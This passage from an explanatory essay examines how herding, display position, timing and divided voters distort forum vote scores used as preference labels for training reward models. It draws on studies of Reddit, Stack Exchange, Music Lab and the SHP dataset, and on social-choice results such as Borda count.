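*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) adds an experiment on 96,486 comments. A downvote lowered the average final score by 37.4%, while an upvote did not raise it significantly. Rank-based tests, which give less weight to a few very high scores, did detect a difference between upvoted comments and controls.

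| Experiment | Effect of a random upvote on the average final score | Effect of a random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments on a news site | +25% | no lasting change |
| Glenski and colleagues, Reddit posts | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Glenski and Weninger, Reddit comments | no significant change | −37.4% |

The figures for Reddit comments are the least reliable of these. If each comment had equal odds of landing in any group, each group should have had about 32,000 comments, give or take a few hundred. Instead, there were 35,704 upvoted comments, 31,830 downvoted ones and 28,952 controls. Chance would almost never produce differences this large, so something else must have affected which comments ended up in which group, and the groups may have differed before anyone voted on them. The post experiment doesn't have this problem, since its groups were almost equal in size.

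The sites also worked differently. On Reddit, a vote can change how many people see an item as well as what they think of it. Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the gain for upvoted posts to greater visibility. They suspect that in long threads a single downvote pushed some comments out of the 200 that Reddit shows by default, and readers can't correct the score of a comment they never see. On the site that Muchnik and colleagues studied, a downvoted comment kept its place, and its author's friends could upvote it. The Reddit results are therefore compatible with the finding that readers correct false downvotes, but they show that developers can't count on such corrections in Reddit data.

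The effects also varied by community. Of Reddit's 500 most active subreddits, 22% showed a significant effect of upvotes on posts and 21.6% showed a significant effect of downvotes, but only 5.4% showed both. The number of posts a subreddit received explained almost none of this variation. AskReddit, a very large board for questions, was among the subreddits that showed both effects.

### The same songs in eight separate markets

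Assigning an early vote at random measures how much that vote matters on average. To test whether early votes can change which item wins, researchers need to run the same competition several times, with the same items and starting point. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) did this with music, in an experiment often called Music Lab.

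Researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and showed them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight separate "worlds". Every song began with zero downloads in each world, and participants saw only the counts from their own.

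The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no download counts, so quality here means popular taste.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also differed more between two worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The songs were the same and the participants were assigned at random, so knowing more about either would not have helped anyone predict which songs would become popular. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

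Salganik and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each participant, so the download counts alone must have caused the differences between worlds. In the second, the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and both the inequality and the unpredictability increased.

In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts showed new participants an inverted popularity ranking, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. Most songs moved towards their false popularity over time, although the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted ranking. Participants in these experiments could download a song or ignore it, but could not downvote an undeserved hit. Readers of the news site had that option, but seldom used it to correct false upvotes.

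### Votes that follow the author

Earlier votes can also influence how readers treat an author's next post. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec studied this in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (2014), using about 140 million votes on 42 million comments from four news communities: CNN, the political site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop.

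The researchers first trained a model to predict a comment's proportion of upvotes from its words alone. They then paired authors who had similar records and had written comments with the same predicted proportion, but where one comment's actual proportion was in the community's top quarter and the other's was in the bottom quarter. On CNN, this gave 35,640 pairs. For each author's next three comments, the researchers compared the actual proportion of upvotes with the proportion the model predicted.

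After a bad reception, authors wrote worse comments, and readers rated those comments even lower than predicted from their text. On CNN, the proportion of upvotes on the later comments in the same thread was 48 percentage points below the prediction. The gap after a good reception was much smaller.

The 48 points probably overstate the bias against authors. The model judged comments by single words and pairs of words, and its predictions correlated at only about 0.22 with the actual proportions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a better model might find a smaller effect. Some of the effect may also reflect disagreement rather than reputation. Someone who keeps defending an unpopular view in one thread will keep attracting downvotes from readers who disagree, and the model may not recognise which side a comment takes. The effect was much weaker when the author moved to another thread,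 as this explanation would predict, but it did not disappear.

A later experiment provides firmer evidence that an author's identity affects how readers vote. Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues (2023), in *Identity effects in social media*, randomly hid or showed the names of people posting on a news site. When names were shown, authors with good reputations got more upvotes, while those with poor reputations got fewer upvotes and more downvotes. Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024), in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*, rechecked the analysis and generally found stronger statistical evidence for its claims.

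A reward model's input doesn't normally include the author's name. But if well-known members of a forum share a way of writing, the labels will favour that style more than its effect on answer quality justifies. A newcomer's equally good answer is more likely to be labelled "rejected".

### What herding does to a preference label

Herding can make a large vote count much less informative than it looks, even if every voter is sensible. Suppose readers arrive one at a time and choose between answers A and B, where A is better. Each reader's own impression is right 60% of the time, and each can see all the earlier choices. The first reader follows their own impression. The second does too, because a conflicting impression would only balance the first reader's choice. If both choose B, the third reader has two impressions in favour of B and at most one in favour of A, and so chooses B as well.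 Every later reader is in the same position, so they all choose B whatever their own impressions. Economists call this an information cascade.

The first two readers both choose A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both choose B with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the process starts again with the next two. The crowd therefore settles on the better answer with probability

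0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.69.

A majority of 1,000 independent readers would almost certainly be right. With the cascade, on average only about four of the 1,000 votes depend on what the reader thought of the answers, so the result is about as reliable as a majority of five independent readers, which is right with probability 0.68.

Real herding is milder. If a false upvote makes the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote, about three-quarters of those viewers' upvotes would have happened anyway. But even weak influence can greatly reduce the information in a large number of votes. If the votes on an answer have an average correlation ρ with one another beyond what the answer itself explains, n votes carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at only 0.01, 1,000 votes carry about as much information as 91 independent votes. The experiments above did not estimate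 ρ, so these numbers are only an illustration.

Herding damages a preference label when it changes the winner, but not when it only widens the better answer's lead. Suppose one answer would have ended with 8 votes and its rival ends with 9. If a chance early upvote raises the first answer's total by 25%, it finishes with 10 and wins, and WorldPM's rule would reverse the label. Anthropic's 2021 rule would discard a pair this close, but it doesn't help when herding pushes an answer over the boundary between two compressed scores.

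These reversals would mostly be harmless noise if chance alone decided who got the first upvote, but early voters are not a random sample. Only 13% of the *GuessTheKarma* players who answered its questionnaire said they voted on Reddit's list of new posts. If a small group like this votes first and others follow, its tastes and opinions will count for more than its size justifies and push many labels in the same direction.

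The game also shows how often vote-based labels match independent judgements. About 50 players judged each of 400 pairs of images without seeing the scores, and the majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs. The figure rose to nearly 90% when one image was in its subreddit's top 5% and the other in the bottom half. Among images with high scores, differences in score did little to predict which one players preferred. Herding may explain some of the mismatches, but display order also affects Reddit scores, and the players' tastes may have differed from those of the original voters. The results also concern images, and text answers may give readers more to judge for themselves. Even so, the results are a reason to distrust a label based on a narrow lead.

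Stanford cites Muchnik and colleagues in its warning about herding in SHP, and thanks Greg Stoddard, one of the creators of *GuessTheKarma*, for raising the issue. It adds that models trained on the dataset may not generalise to settings where people vote without seeing the score or after conferring. SHP's rule that the preferred comment can't be the older one gives some protection, because the older comment had longer to benefit from herding and still lost. But the newer comment may have won because of a lucky first vote. Stanford also says it is unclear whether herding changes a user's preference temporarily or permanently. The label matches what the voter now prefers only if the change lasts; otherwise, developers are training the model on a preference the voter no longer has.

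## Timing and visibility: which answers get read

Even readers who ignore the displayed scores can vote only on the answers they read. The third premise, that competing answers had the same exposure, is often false because answers are posted at different times and only one can appear first on the page.

Suppose someone asks how to keep a cast-iron pan from rusting, and readers vote without copying each other. One answer appears within ten minutes. Eventually 1,000 people read it and 5% upvote it, giving it 50 votes. A second answer appears the next morning, when most of the interest has passed. Only 400 people read it, but 8% upvote it, giving it 32 votes. The first answer wins by 18 votes, although readers of the second were more likely to upvote it. With 1,000 readers, the second answer would have had about 80 votes. WorldPM's rule would label the second answer "rejected", and so would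 Anthropic's 2021 rule, which compresses the two scores to 6 and 5 if the asker accepted neither answer.

Dividing each answer's votes by its number of readers would correct the ranking, but developers can't do this with public data because Stack Exchange publishes view counts for questions but not for individual answers.

### The loop between votes and placement

Stack Overflow puts the highest-scoring answer first by default, as its blog post *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) explains. The first answer posted can collect votes before any other answer exists. The next one starts at zero and appears below it. Readers begin at the top, and many probably leave once they have something that works. The first answer therefore keeps gaining votes faster, and its lead keeps it at the top. *New “Best” comment sorting system*, a LessWrong announcement, describes the same problem with sorting comments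 by score, which favours those posted early.

Reddit's remedy, which LessWrong copied, was to sort comments by a cautious estimate of their share of upvotes. The estimate uses a formula from 1927 to calculate a lower bound that the true share exceeds with 95% confidence. A comment with one upvote and no downvotes has a bound of about 27%, because a single vote is weak evidence. A comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote has a bound of about 68%, so it appears above a comment with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, whose bound is about 56%, even though the second comment has a higher net score (20 versus 9).

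This order helps a good late comment climb the page, but it doesn't give the comment the votes it missed, and developers build preference pairs from votes. Stack Overflow doubted that the method would be as useful on its site, where few questions had more than 30 answers and readers might be confused to see a low-scoring answer above a high-scoring one.

On Reddit, a comment's visibility also depends on the comments above it in the thread. Glenski and Weninger explain that the site ranks a reply only against other replies to the same comment, so a mediocre reply to a popular comment can have more readers than a good reply to an obscure one. This didn't affect Anthropic's Reddit pairs, because both final comments in a pair replied to the same parent. But one could still have been posted earlier or shown higher among the replies.

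### Measured effects of position and timing

*Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) isolates the effect of position on Hacker News by comparing links that entered the site's main ranking with exactly three upvotes and within 30 minutes of submission. These links had done equally well so far, but some entered on the first page and others on the second or third, depending on the scores and ages of the other links at that moment. Links that started on the first page ended with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for those that started on the second page and 4 for those that started on the third.

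Stoddard also discusses an earlier study by Gilbert, which found that more than half of the popular images on Reddit were reposts. The same picture could get no votes the first time it was posted and thousands the second or third time.

Rival answers usually share a page, whereas links compete for a place on a site's front page. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) measured how an answer's position affects its votes on three Stack Exchange sites, covering English usage, mathematics and computer troubleshooting. They couldn't simply compare high and low positions, because good answers tend to rise, so they needed something that changes an answer's position without changing its quality.

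Economists call this an instrumental variable. To estimate how education affects earnings, for example, some have used the distance from a person's home to the nearest college. Living near a college makes people more likely to attend, and the method works only if it doesn't affect their earnings in any other way. Dev and colleagues used how soon an answer arrived after the question and whether it was first, second or later as their instruments.

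Their method has three steps:

1. For each question, they found the moment by which its answers had received the first 5% of their eventual votes. They recorded each answer's score and position at that moment, and counted the votes that came afterwards.
2. They used the answer's timing, together with its author's reputation, to predict its early score and position.
3. They estimated how the later votes depended on these predicted values. If timing has no connection with quality, the result shows the effect of early votes and position, and not the effect of better writing.

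For comparison, an ordinary regression uses the actual early scores and positions, so its results also include the effect of quality. Larger numbers in the table mean a stronger effect on later votes.

| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, instrumental variables | Position, ordinary regression | Position, instrumental variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
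| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Computer troubleshooting | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

Ordinary regression roughly doubled the apparent effect of early votes, presumably because good answers attract votes both early and late. On two of the sites, it also understated the effect of an answer's position. Position mattered more than twice as much for computer troubleshooting as for mathematics, so no single correction would suit every forum.

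These estimates assume that timing affects later votes only through early votes and position, which the researchers can't test. The first people to answer may know the subject well, or they may rush and leave something out, and either would continue to affect the votes. Dev and colleagues adjusted for the answerer's reputation but acknowledge that it doesn't fully capture expertise. The sign of the position effect is also puzzling. They number the top position 1, so a positive coefficient should mean that answers lower down gained more votes, yet they interpret it as an advantage for answers higher up. They may have reversed the numbering for the regression, but they don't mention it. The effect sizes in the table are therefore less certain than the general finding, which agrees with Stoddard's.

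*Talking to the crowd* (2015) found that Reddit comments posted early in a discussion were more likely to have high scores. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024), a study of peer support for mental health on Reddit, compared the timing of comments with separate ratings of their quality. The earliest comments were of lower quality, possibly because bots wrote many of them, but they still tended to receive the most upvotes.

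The researchers then simulated voters who arrived at a steady rate and chose at random among the comments already posted. The first 30% of real comments got more upvotes than their extra time on the page would explain in this simulation. Better placement or herding could account for the rest. But if most real voters arrive soon after a post appears, the simulation understates the advantage of that extra time.

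*Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) found that later comments tended to score higher in r/AskReddit, r/science, r/news and r/4chan, while earlier ones did better in the other communities it studied. The paper suggests that a long discussion may attract several bursts of readers, each bringing new votes. A late comment in such a discussion may have more readers than an early one.

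### What SHP's timestamp rule does

SHP, the Stanford dataset, keeps a pair of comments only when the later one had the higher score. This rule drops the two answers about the cast-iron pan, because the earlier one has 50 votes and the later one has 32. Dropping them avoids a wrong label but loses the information that the later answer was better.

The second answer would have needed more than 50 votes from its 400 readers to enter the dataset as the winner. That is a rate above 12.5%, more than two and a half times the first answer's. The rule therefore selects late comments that were much more appealing than earlier ones or had some other advantage.

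Using only pairs in which the newer comment has the higher score is also unfair to the first comment on a post, which can never be the preferred answer. It is left out if it outscores every later comment, and enters as the rejected answer if one of them outscores it. Because the preferred comment is always the newer one, a reward model could learn to favour signs of lateness, such as "as others have said", whether or not they make an answer more useful.

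The rule also assumes that the later comment had fewer readers, and display order can make this false. Suppose an early comment gets 30 votes from 300 readers, a rate of 10%. The post then becomes popular while a newer comment is at the top, and 1,000 people read that comment. It gets 50 votes, a rate of 5%. The rule keeps this pair and labels the less appealing comment as preferred, an error that herding can also produce.

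The dataset's documentation also contradicts itself about the order of the comments. In the list of selection criteria, Stanford requires that the preferred comment, A, "was written no later than B", the rejected one. Elsewhere on the same page, the researchers explain that A must come after B. The line in the criteria is almost certainly a slip, because the dataset also records how many seconds after B each A appeared, and that value is never negative. A developer who followed the line would keep the pairs that the rule was meant to remove.

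Another option is to compare items posted close together. *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (2017) did this with Reddit submissions and found that even an hour's difference was probably too long in some subreddits. Applied to answers, the method would let either the earlier or the later one win, so it wouldn't favour late arrivals. But it would discard most pairs, and the site could still display one answer above the other.

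### Estimating votes under equal exposure

Instead of discarding pairs, some researchers have tried to estimate how people would have voted if every item had been equally visible. Stoddard did this for links on Reddit and Hacker News by recording their votes and positions every ten minutes. Because links move up and down the page, a statistical model can separate the effect of position from a link's appeal. The model also accounts for the link's age and displayed score.

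Stoddard tested the model on data from the Music Lab experiment. Using data from the groups that saw download counts, the model predicted downloads among people who saw the songs in random order without counts, and explained 80% of the variation. On Reddit and Hacker News, a link's estimated appeal correlated with its actual score at between 0.54 and 0.80. This is good evidence that scores are far from arbitrary once people have seen the items. However, only about 1,500 of the 5,000 links submitted to Hacker News during the study ever entered the main ranking, and the model can't estimate the appeal of links that hardly anyone saw.

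*Beyond Exchangeability* (Lee, Jin and Mimno, 2016) presents the Chinese Voting Process, a method for answers and reviews. It is named after the Chinese restaurant process, a statistical model in which new customers tend to join the fullest tables. The method uses the order in which votes arrived and treats each vote as the result of two choices.

The voter first chooses an answer, with probability proportional to (1 / (1 + rank))^τ, where τ measures how strongly a community favours the top of the page. If there are three answers and τ is 1, the top one gets about 46% of the votes, the second 31% and the third 23%. If τ is 2, the shares are about 59%, 26% and 15%.

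Second, the voter chooses between an upvote and a downvote:

P(upvote) = sigmoid(q + λr + μs + νu).

Here r is the share of earlier votes that were positive, s is the share that were negative, and u is the answer's length compared with its rivals. The weights λ and μ measure how much earlier votes influence a community's voters, and ν measures whether voters on a particular question prefer long answers. The answer's estimated intrinsic quality is q. The researchers fit λ, μ, ν and q together, choosing values that best explain the observed sequence of votes while penalising extreme ones.

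Suppose one answer gets three upvotes followed by three downvotes, while another gets the same six votes in alternation. Both have a net total of zero, but in Lee and colleagues' calculation the first answer ends with an estimated quality of −0.175 and the second with −0.166. The first answer's estimate rises to 0.574 after three upvotes, then drops to 0.237 after the first downvote. That downvote went against a clear majority, so it counts in the model as stronger evidence about quality.

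The researchers tested the method on 82 Stack Exchange forums and 363 Amazon products. For the first 50 votes on an item, it was generally better than a model based on vote totals at predicting which answer a voter would choose, but after that the two did equally well. To test the quality estimates, they used software to rate how positive the comments below each answer were. Comments tended to be more positive on answers with a higher displayed rank or higher estimated quality, but they matched estimated quality more closely.

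With everything else equal, the Chinese Voting Process would still give the second answer about the pan a lower quality estimate than the first. The 950 people who read the first answer without voting left no record, and neither did the 368 who did the same with the second. The model's input would therefore be 50 upvotes in a row for the first answer and 32 in a row for the second, and the longer run is more evidence that an answer attracts upvotes.

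### Counterfactual Voting Adjustment

Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, extended this work. The older method uses display rank to predict which answer receives a vote, but not whether the vote is positive. The new one adds rank to the second calculation:

P(upvote) = sigmoid(q + λR + νL + β / (1 + D)).

R is the share of earlier votes that were positive, L is the answer's relative length, and D is its display rank. A positive β means that an answer near the top is more likely to receive an upvote than a downvote, even if its quality is the same.

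The method first reconstructs the votes and ranks for every question and fits the equation to them. For each answer, it then calculates the chance of an upvote under many combinations of rank and earlier votes, and averages these chances. Because it uses the same range of combinations for every answer, the average estimates how people would have voted on the same text if its rank and earlier votes had given it no advantage over the others.

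In one example, two answers each receive three upvotes, but one is always first on the page and the other always second. The model estimates the first answer's quality at 0.466 and the second's at 0.486, because upvotes are harder to get lower on the page. In a matching example with three downvotes each, the lower answer gets the worse estimate. But Liu and colleagues fitted the two examples separately, which allowed β to be positive in one and negative in the other. A real community has a single β. If it is positive, a downvote on a lower answer is less surprising, so the model should give it less weight, which is the opposite of what happens in the second example.

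The adjustment also assumes that only features people notice before reading can affect both an answer's current standing and its next vote. Length is the only such feature in the model. This is a strong assumption, because an answer's quality also affects both. The term q may partly correct for this, but Liu and colleagues list the assumption among the study's limitations.

They tested the method in three ways. In the first, a semi-synthetic test, they created artificial votes for communities modelled on real ones. They gave each answer a random "true" quality, then used their own equation, with weights learned from real data, to decide whether each vote was positive. Because their own model generated the votes, this test can show that the method recovers quality when people vote as the model assumes, but not that people actually vote this way.

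The other two tests used real answers. One compared the rankings with the sentiment of readers' comments, and the other compared them with helpfulness ratings from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The table gives the results for Stack Exchange's politics site as Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Standard | Raw vote score | Chinese Voting Process | Counterfactual Voting Adjustment |
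|---|---|---|---|
| Quality assigned in the simulation | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of comments | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o's helpfulness rating | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.26 means that two rankings put about 63% of pairs in the same order, compared with 54% for a tau of 0.08, which is a modest improvement. The new method beat both alternatives in about three-quarters of the 120 largest communities, whether the standard was sentiment or helpfulness.

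The two standards are not independent, because Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the comments and told it to consider them when rating helpfulness. Comments may also reflect whether readers agree with an answer rather than how good it is. On a politics site, readers who reject an answer's conclusion may write hostile comments below it, which would lower its measured quality by both standards.

### Agreement under equal exposure

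Correcting for exposure can help an unpopular answer somewhat. Downvotes from readers who dislike its conclusion push it down the page, where fewer sympathetic readers see it. A good correction could make up for those missing readers, but it would still count the original downvotes.

Suppose 1,000 people on the board for gun owners read both of the earlier answers about waiting periods, in random order and with the scores hidden. 800 of them oppose waiting periods and 200 support them. The careful answer, which concludes that waiting periods probably prevent suicides, gets upvotes from 5% of opponents and 20% of supporters, or 40 + 40 = 80 votes. The careless answer gets upvotes from 15% of opponents and 2% of supporters, or 120 + 4 = 124 votes. The careless answer gets more votes even though both answers had the same exposure and nobody could be influenced by earlier votes.

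Neither statistical method can fix this, because both adjust for a text's circumstances while holding the text itself, including its conclusion, constant. If readers upvote an answer because they share its conclusion, the model counts that agreement in q, along with accuracy and clarity. Stoddard's definition of quality, the score an article would have received under unbiased display, has the same limitation.

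Adjusting for herding can even make the problem worse on a contested question. Both methods give extra weight to a vote against the majority, on the assumption that the voter had a good reason to resist the crowd. If an answer has ten upvotes from people who share its conclusion, and the next reader is on the other side and downvotes it, that vote may reflect only disagreement. Both methods would treat it as unusually strong evidence of low quality.

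## Adding up votes when voters are divided

The careful answer about waiting periods lost even with equal exposure and hidden scores, because most of its readers opposed its conclusion. This calls into question the fourth premise, that a vote total represents the views of the people the model will serve.

### When the majority's answer wins

Suppose each voter's response to an answer is

q + λa.

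Here q is the answer's quality, a is +1 if the voter agrees with its conclusion and −1 if they disagree, and λ is the weight voters give to agreement. A higher response makes an upvote more likely, so the answer with the higher average response gets the higher score.

For example, 70% of a board's voters might hold one view and 30% the opposite view. Answer A argues for the minority's view and has a quality of 0.6. Answer B argues for the majority's view and has a quality of 0.4. Average agreement is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 for A and +0.4 for B, so the average response is 0.6 − 0.4λ for A and 0.4 + 0.4λ for B.

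If voters ignore conclusions, λ is 0 and A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The answers tie when λ is 0.25, and B wins when λ is higher. At λ = 0.5, A averages 0.4 and B averages 0.6, the reverse of their quality scores.

How much partisanship it takes to reverse the order depends on how one-sided the board is. If a share m of voters holds the majority view, B wins when

λ > (q(A) − q(B)) / (2(2m − 1)).

With a 55–45 split, λ has to exceed 1 for agreement to outweigh quality. With a 90–10 split, it only has to exceed 0.125. If the board splits evenly, agreement averages zero for both answers, so quality decides whatever λ is. Voting habits that do no damage on an evenly split board can therefore do a lot on a one-sided one.

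The even split helps only if both sides are equally partisan. Suppose half the voters share B's view with a λ of 0.8, and the other half share A's view with a λ of 0.2. The average response is then 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, so the more partisan half wins. Unequal turnout would have a similar effect.

The view held by most of the board's voters may also be a minority view among the model's users. Stanford notes that Reddit users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. If 60% of a chatbot's users share A's view, their average response at λ = 0.5 is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, but a model trained on the board's votes learns to rank B above A.

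### From a narrow lead to a certain label

An average can also be far from every voter's response. At λ = 0.5, majority voters respond to A with 0.1 and to B with 0.9, while minority voters respond with 1.1 and −0.1. The averages are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, and no voter is close to them. A preference label contains even less information than the averages, because it records only which answer scored higher.

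With many voters, even a slight majority makes the label almost certain. Suppose 52% of people prefer one kind of answer to another, and the label for each pair goes to whichever answer more voters prefer. The last column of the table shows the reward difference that the Bradley-Terry model would fit to many such labels.

| Independent voters per pair | Chance that the 52% side gets the label | Fitted reward difference |
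|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.08 |
| 101 | 66% | 0.65 |
| 1,001 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 10,001 | 99.997% | 10.4 |

Public opinion is the same in every row, but the reward model would treat the first case as nearly a tie and the last as certain. Herding slows this growth in confidence, because voters who copy one another add fewer independent votes.

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) proved a general version of this for simple classifiers in *How many labelers do you have?*. Replacing several people's labels with the majority's choice makes the fitted model overconfident, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of people. Training on every individual label avoids this bias if the model makes the right assumptions about how people choose.

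They also found that majority labels have an advantage when the model's assumptions about people's errors are wrong. As the number of labellers grows, a model trained on majority labels keeps getting more accurate, while one trained on all the labels stops improving. But their theory assumes that everyone applies the same rule and differs only in how reliably they apply it. That assumption is reasonable for programmers testing a fix, but not for two camps with opposite views on gun control, because the minority isn't misapplying the majority's rule.

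Reward models trained on paid annotators' choices have the same problem. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. One of the paper's models, trained on combined helpfulness scores, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite answers. The gap was only 0.86 points for pairs that most annotators called a tie. Training on each annotator's judgement separately didn't solve the problem. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, technical level or an unclear prompt, so voters can be divided on questions unrelated to politics.

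In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in a pair. A popular reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for 44 prompts with a single correct answer, but at only 0.57 for 106 prompts with several. The sample is small, and the annotators were guessing other people's preferences, but the result fits the same pattern.

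### Controversial and ignored answers

A vote score is upvotes minus downvotes, so an answer that divides its readers can get the same score as one that hardly anybody voted on. A comment with 300 upvotes and 298 downvotes scores 2, and so does a comment with two upvotes and no downvotes. If a developer pairs each of them with a rival that scored 20, both become "rejected" answers, although 300 people upvoted the first.

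Totals can also favour controversial answers. As *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) points out, a comment with 4,500 upvotes and 4,000 downvotes has a higher total than one with 400 upvotes and no downvotes. Ranking by Reddit's cautious estimate of the upvote share would reverse the order, but a developer who used that estimate for labels would be treating any division among voters as a fault in the answer. On an evenly divided board where most people vote by opinion, even an excellent answer can't get upvotes from much more than half of the voters.

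The net total and the upvote share are more informative together than separately. If a post has a net total of 100 and 66% of its votes are upvotes, it has about 313 votes, including 106 downvotes. If 91% are upvotes, it has about 122 votes, including 11 downvotes. These percentages are typical of the controversial and uncontroversial posts that Hessel and Lee (2019) studied in *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features*. In each of six subreddits, they ranked posts by upvote share and called the bottom quarter controversial and the top quarter uncontroversial. The average share was 66–72% in the controversial groups and 90–93% in the uncontroversial groups.

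Reddit doesn't publish the true number of votes, so Hessel and Lee excluded posts with fewer than 30 comments to leave out those that few people had noticed. Reddit also adds noise to the published upvote percentages to hinder manipulation, so they requested each one ten times and took the average. They found that controversy depends on the audience. The phrase "my parents" was associated with controversy on a board about personal finance, where posters might be living with their parents, but with a lack of controversy on a board about relationships.

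SHP includes the upvote share for each question but only the net score for each comment, so developers can't tell a controversial comment from an ignored one. This wastes one of the main strengths of forum data, the large number of voters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, notes that when only three annotators judge a post, a 2–1 split may just mean that one of them misread it. Misreading is much less likely to explain a 400–200 split among forum voters, but developers need both counts to know that the vote was split.

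### Borda count and hidden differences between voters

Developers usually pool pairs from many people or boards without including who made each choice in the reward model's input. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from that input, such as their income or politics. They proved that under ideal conditions, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule.

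In an election with ranked ballots, a candidate gets one Borda point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. For a reward model, an answer's Borda count is its average win rate, meaning the probability that a random person prefers it to another random answer to the same prompt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that a reward model trained to its optimum ranks the answers to a prompt by their actual win rates. At that optimum, the win rate that the model predicts for each answer equals the actual one, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate.

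This rule can favour a compromise over the majority's first choice. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value option A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option B has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the others, and option C has a value of 2 for everyone. A beats both rivals by 60% to 40% and has the highest average value, 6, compared with 2.8 for B. But B beats C by 90% to 10%, so its average win rate is 65%, compared with 60% for A. The reward model therefore ranks B first, which suits the 40% of people who get nothing from A. Halpern and colleagues say Borda count rewards broad acceptability and ranks polarising answers lower. Critics object that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

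The rule protects a minority much less when people choose between only two answers, because the majority's choice then always wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value from the information and 20% gain 10. The average user gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but users prefer the answer without the information in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this kind of loss "minority erasure".

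Better training on the same comparisons can't solve this in general. Suppose half of a population gains 3 points from an answer and the other half loses 1, for an average gain of 1. In another population, half gain 1 and half lose 3, for an average loss of 1. Comparisons would split evenly in both populations, so no method could tell from them whether the answer does more good than harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the reward model ranks answers by their average value if people's individual differences affect every answer in the same random way. That condition may roughly hold for answers about rust on a pan, but on a contested question, people's differences affect opposing answers in opposite directions.

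Halpern and colleagues report that under some conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the types of voter in a population, because researchers can see which preferences the same people hold. Developers can't do this with vote totals, since a total doesn't show whether the same people upvoted two answers. Bridging, which scores an item by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree with each other, also needs information about individual voters or their groups.

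Borda count also depends on which answers are available. On the 70–30 board, if each voter chooses the answer on their own side, A's win rate against B is 30%. If people then post two paraphrases of A that everyone finds slightly worse than the original, A beats both every time, and its average win rate rises to (30 + 100 + 100) / 3 ≈ 77%. B beats all three by 70% to 30%, so its average stays at 70%, and A now ranks first even though no one has changed their mind. On a one-sided board, most extra answers will probably argue for the majority's view, which would help the majority's best answer instead.

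These results assume that a developer has many individual choices between every pair of answers, and that the model can give each answer any reward. Forum data differ because the developer adds up the votes before making a label. Halpern and colleagues explain that taking the majority's choice first leads to a different rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many rivals each one beats. Vote scores put the answers within a thread in a single order, so Copeland's rule reproduces that order.

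Borda count also matters when developers combine boards. Two boards with opposite politics may discuss the same question and label similar answers in opposite ways. If the reward model's input doesn't show which board a pair came from, the board is hidden context, and the model averages the conflicting labels. A board that supplies more pairs has more influence on the result. People can therefore lose influence both because they are a minority on their own board and because their board is small.

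### SHP's score floor and r/changemyview

SHP's minimum comment score of 2 excludes answers that a board voted down, so disagreement appears in the remaining answers only as a smaller surplus of upvotes over downvotes. The minimum is also more likely to exclude answers from one side of a contested question than from the other.

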